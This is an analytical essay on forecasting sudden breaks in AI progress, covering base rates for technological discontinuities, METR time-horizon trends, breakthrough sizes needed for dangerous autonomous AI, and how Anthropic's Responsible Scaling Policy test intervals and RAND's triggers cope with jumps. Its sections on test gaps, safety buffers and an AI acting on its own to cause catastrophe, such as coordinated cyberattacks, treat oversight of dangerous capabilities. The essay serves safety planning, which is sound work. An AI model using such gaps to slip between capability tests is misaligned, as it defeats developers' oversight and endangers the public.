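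Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, he judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of those, or 8% of all the technologies, would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. The big discontinuities came on average 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity and, if it does have one, a 2% chance each year, but said he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

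The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technologies. AI Impacts had 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, and 11 of them had a large discontinuity. None of its six measures closer to a product's purpose had one. This suggests that AI's overall usefulness may grow more smoothly than its scores on single benchmarks, though six measures is a small sample. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but commenters on Sempere's post pointed out that the model's loss followed a predicted curve. Another commenter objected that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures, and that it matters more whether a development surprises the people who make decisions.

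These studies also measure jumps in years of earlier progress, which makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a roughly 145,000-fold increase. GPT-5 arrived about 14 months ahead of the straight line fitted to earlier models, so the acceleration of 2024 would not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also found no discontinuities in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The historical rates may be reasonable for enormous jumps, but we can learn little from them about the smaller breaks that can ruin a forecast one or two years ahead.

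### One break in six years

For breaks of that size, a forecaster has little to go on except AI's recent history. Suppose she counts the acceleration of 2024 as the only trend break in the six years from 2020. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which breaks arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The best single estimate of λ is 1/6, or about 0.17, but very different rates could have produced the same record.

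To find the lowest plausible rate, she asks how small λ could be before even one break in six years would have had only a 2.5% chance. For the highest, she asks how large λ could be before seeing no more than one break would have had only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−6λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.004

e^(−6λ)(1 + 6λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.93

If λ is the yearly rate of breaks, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2λ). The best estimate of that chance is 28%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 84%.

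Even a long history leaves the rate of breaks uncertain. Scott Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, counts two breaks in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and the one in 2024. Two breaks in 16 years give a range of 3% to 59% for the chance of another within two years, and counting from the first break makes the rate look too high. If breaks came once every six years, 60 years of data would still leave a range of about 15% to 46%.

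A forecaster can average over the possible rates instead of choosing one. If she considered all rates equally likely before looking at the data, the chance of a break within two years is 1 − (6/8)², or 44%. If she considered all orders of magnitude of the rate equally likely, the chance is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. Neither starting point is obviously right, but both give a usable probability well above zero.

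### Adding a jump to the trend

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months. A forecaster who extends this trend expects six doublings over two years, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. She then allows a 30% chance of a break in the trend that would add three doublings. Her new forecast is a mixture of two normal distributions, with 70% of the weight on one centred on six doublings and 30% on one centred on nine.

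| Forecast for two years ahead | Trend alone | Trend with a possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 doublings | 6.7 doublings |
| 95th percentile | 8.5 doublings | 10.5 doublings |
| Chance of more than 9 doublings | 2.3% | 17% |
| Chance of more than 12 doublings | 0.003% | 0.7% |

The median barely changes, so two people could agree about the most likely future and still disagree by a factor of seven about the chance of more than nine doublings. A developer who prepares for the 95th percentile has to plan for a horizon four times as long.

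The upper tail is also the least certain part of the forecast. The chance of more than nine doublings is 17% if a jump has a 30% chance of happening, but 3% if the jump has a 1% chance and 42% if it has an 84% chance. Halving the size of the jump to one and a half doublings cuts the 17% to about 6%.

Some breaks change the pace of progress as well as the level. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by what AI Impacts counted as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If the time horizon began doubling twice as fast one year into the two-year forecast, it would gain the same three extra doublings by the end of the second year, and nine by the end of the fourth.

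The forecaster also has to avoid counting breaks twice, because a trend fitted across earlier breaks already includes their average effect. If Ge and colleagues are right that a long exponential consists of gains from successive methods, the trend will continue only if new methods keep arriving. In that case, she should include a chance that progress stalls as well as a chance that it jumps.

### Can a wide forecast be wrong?

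The log score penalises unnecessary width, which answers the objection that a forecast with such a long tail can't be wrong because it allows for almost anything. The table gives each forecast's score, which is the logarithm of the height of its curve at the actual result, and higher is better. It also includes two vaguer forecasts, a bell curve with twice the trend's standard deviation and an even spread from 0 to 20 doublings.

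| Actual result | Trend alone | Trend with a possible jump | Wide bell curve | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 doublings | −1.32 | −1.62 | −2.02 | −3.00 |
| 9 doublings | −3.32 | −2.25 | −2.52 | −3.00 |
| 12 doublings | −9.32 | −4.52 | −4.02 | −3.00 |

The even spread is almost impossible to refute, but it scores worst whenever the trend continues. If the trend forecaster has the right standard deviation, the wide bell curve scores 0.32 worse on average. After ten independent results, the evidence would favour the narrower forecast by about 24 to 1.

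Allowing for a jump worsens the score by 0.30 if the trend continues exactly, but improves it by 1.07 if the result is nine doublings and by 4.8 if it is twelve. Averaged over all possible results, the 30% allowance improves the score if the true chance of a jump is above about 10%. A forecaster who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 84% therefore has a good reason to include the allowance. The critic is right, though, that independent results arrive slowly in AI, so someone who gives needlessly wide ranges may not be marked down for years.

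### Is a breakthrough likely, and would it be large enough?

Relying mostly on the trend has worked fairly well. Extrapolation gave useful forecasts on average for the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. Alexander argues that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress has mostly proved right, and that the 2024 kink in the trend was probably too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude in her forecast. But a kink that hardly affects a forecast for the 2050s can still make one for next year badly wrong, as happened with the FrontierMath forecasts made just before o3.

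Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but objects that there is no trend to extrapolate for tasks AI can't do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for, and deep learning proved them wrong. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

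Erdil would instead start from what the human brain needs. By his estimates, developers already have enough computing power to run and train a system comparable to a brain, and for most tasks enough data, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, and he puts AI developers' total so far at between 10^26 and 10^30. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^30 to 10^45, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. He halves this for uncertainty about the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, before allowing for ways developers could do better than evolution.

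This result depends mostly on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which no data support. Forecasts based on the brain have also failed, such as Moravec's prediction of AGI by 2010. Still, Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement, because humans have no specially efficient algorithm for it, and later progress in research mathematics fits that expectation.

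Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument allows for breakthroughs without naming any. By Alexander's account, he reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, the many people looking for something better would probably find it first, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra's date. Small chances can add up. If ten independent lines of research each have a 5% chance of a breakthrough within two years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

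In practice the lines of research share people, ideas and computing power, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. We also can't tell from the argument when the breakthrough would come or how large it would be. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that timelines would be shorter, but he attributes this to rapid improvement in deep learning, with no new paradigm so far. The shorter timelines are therefore not evidence of how often new paradigms appear.

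Even if a breakthrough is likely, it may be too small to make AI dangerous. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* assumes that an AI system acting on its own would need a time horizon of at least one working year, or 2,000 hours, to cause a catastrophe. The best models at the time had a horizon of about two hours, so they needed a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take five years. To reach 2,000 hours in six months, the horizon would have to double every two or three weeks.

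The post compares this with two past breakthroughs. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient, which the writer converts into 9 to 15 months of progress. GPT-2 came two years after the first transformer paper. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, may have equalled five or more years of progress, but only in one narrow field. The writer concludes that the chance of a one-year horizon within six months was below 2%, or about 3% after allowing for unknowns.

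The transformer's value is probably higher than that, as the writer suspected. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 10- to 50-fold gain equals 12 to 20 months of growth, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 352-fold gain at 2023 scale equals two and a half years. But that larger gain appeared gradually as developers used more compute, which supports the writer's point that even a great invention need not cause a sudden jump.

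The safety margin has shrunk since then. METR reported a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. A one-year horizon is seven doublings from there, which would take 28 months at a four-month doubling time. Progress would now have to speed up about fivefold, instead of tenfold, to cover that in six months. The 3% also covers only six months. If it stayed the same for each six-month period, it would add up to about 17% over three years.

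A commenter questioned the threshold, arguing that people can split much long work into shorter pieces, so a catastrophe might need a year of labour without any single task that takes a year. He suggested huge coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure as an example, and thought models with a reliable one-month horizon might be at no disadvantage to humans. A one-month horizon (167 hours) is only 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, close to the size of the jump in the mixture forecast.

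### Which jumps could people have seen coming?

Some past jumps were foreseeable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, so it can cross an ocean only at very high speed. Anyone who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted that the time needed to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic would drop sharply as soon as rockets had the range.

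The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, followed a similar pattern. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the whole way. The 1919 flight crossed about four times as fast as the best ships.

AI agents face a comparable threshold on long tasks because every step has to work, so a forecaster who measures success on single steps has some chance of predicting a jump in success on whole tasks. Someone can also foresee a change of method, as Kokotajlo did in a 2021 essay when he expected developers to make models work longer before answering.

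Other jumps came with little or no warning. Until 1986, physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons depended on a newly discovered physical process, and they were already worth a huge investment by the time people understood they were possible. Tracking component skills can therefore reduce the number of surprises, but the forecast still needs a general allowance for the rest.

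### When AI does the research

All these rates come from periods when humans did nearly all the research, and Sempere noted that his estimates might not apply once that changes. If the rate of breaks is proportional to research effort and AI doubles that effort, the best estimate goes from one break every six years to one every three. The chance of a break within two years would then rise from 28% to 49%.

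Doubling the effort may produce much less than double the progress, for example if experiments have to wait for chips. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field may need more automation just to keep up its current pace. Automation alone therefore doesn't prove that progress will speed up.

Soon after GPT-5 came out, METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At 10.7 times a year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 million in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow about 1,200 times a year.

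The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that the most likely source of acceleration was improvement to models after their main training, which is also how reasoning models came about.

METR then asked for the same probability, assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level, and much less about what would follow if it did. Neither group considered superhuman scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks very informative, since many participants already expected them by 2027.

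With 18 participants, one or two people can shift a median considerably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants also seem to have understood the question differently. The question would be hard to resolve because METR defines effective compute by how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the new model, after about three months of adaptation. That test would be too expensive to run, so the question relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge whether models are equally capable. The study is still a useful record of how much weight informed people gave to a very large break, which neither group treated as negligible.

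### Safety margins and test intervals

A developer has to decide on safeguards even if the forecasts never become precise. In the mixture forecast, the chance of more than nine doublings was between 3% and 42%, depending on how often breaks occur. Wherever the chance lies in this range, a safeguard that would prevent all the harm from such a rise is worth building if it costs less than 3% of that harm and not worth building if it costs more than 42%. The developer needs a better forecast only for safeguards whose cost lies in between.

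Developers also try to limit how far a model can advance between tests. Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks are called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts that the original 2023 policy required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. It included a buffer intended to keep a model that passed its tests below the danger level even after a sixfold scale-up. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, effective compute grows fourfold in seven months and sixfold in nine.

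A sixfold buffer is reasonable if progress is smooth, but one transformer-sized advance, worth a 10- to 50-fold gain, would exceed it at once. Anthropic (2026) records that when the company revised the policy in October 2024, it admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, although OpenAI had released the first reasoning models a month earlier. It said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

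The revised policy required full tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, excluding improvements made after the main training, or six months of such improvements. Reasoning training falls under the six-month rule. R1's extra training was equivalent to roughly a fivefold increase in compute, based on the index figures for DeepSeek's models, so a similar gain could have exceeded the fourfold limit without requiring a test for months. A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period also allowed the company to release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, but did not define that distance.

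Frequent tests can shorten the time before anyone notices a jump, though they can't make it smaller. If a break occurs once every six years on average, the chance of one falling between two tests is 8% for a six-month interval and 4% for a three-month one. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and found that the extra time improved them, so it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. This was a trade-off, because a careless test can miss the ability it is meant to detect.

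### Agreed triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a danger threshold.

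Anthropic calls for its strongest protections if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if progress becomes twice as fast and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. On the same baseline, the threefold acceleration in METR's study would mean 729-fold growth in a year.

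This trigger works better for a lasting acceleration than for a single jump. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, so it can include the faster progress since 2024. The acceleration of 2024 would probably not have met the trigger, because the best estimates are slightly below a doubling and researchers don't attribute it to automated research. Anthropic can also act when it expects a doubling. That would give it more time, but it would require a kind of forecast that still has no track record.

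The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues recommends broader triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would prompt governments to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. But the report warns against triggers that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A trigger that requires a named body to conduct a review within a month might work better, because officials could respond to unforeseen circumstances.

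Each approach allows for a different kind of surprise:

| Approach | What prompts action | Surprise it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | An advance worth less than a sixfold scale-up |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute before later training, or six months of later improvements | Fairly smooth progress, with a margin of unstated size |
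| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI that can replace researchers, or a doubled pace | A sustained acceleration caused by AI |
| RAND, 2026 | Milestones that prompt a review | A jump of any size, if monitoring detects it in time |

RAND does not need to estimate the size of a jump because it uses forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Similarly, a government could plan for AI automating most research within two years, and see which preparations would also be useful if that took twenty. Expertise in testing AI systems would be valuable in either case. Strict safety rules that take effect soon make sense mainly if powerful AI is near. If it isn't, they could favour large companies or hold back useful defences.

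Sarma and colleagues would base help for displaced workers on observed changes in employment, although governments have to build the programmes beforehand. For security, they would instead have governments act as soon as a model shows a dangerous ability and plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared could do far more harm than preparing too early. They want governments to follow several indicators continuously, since yearly reviews may be too slow.

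Even continuous monitoring gives enough warning only if the horizon that triggers action is low enough. Suppose a developer needs a year to build safeguards for models with a 167-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the developer has to start three doublings earlier, at 21 hours. To keep a full year's warning despite a sudden jump of three doublings, it would have to start at 2.6 hours, which GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025.
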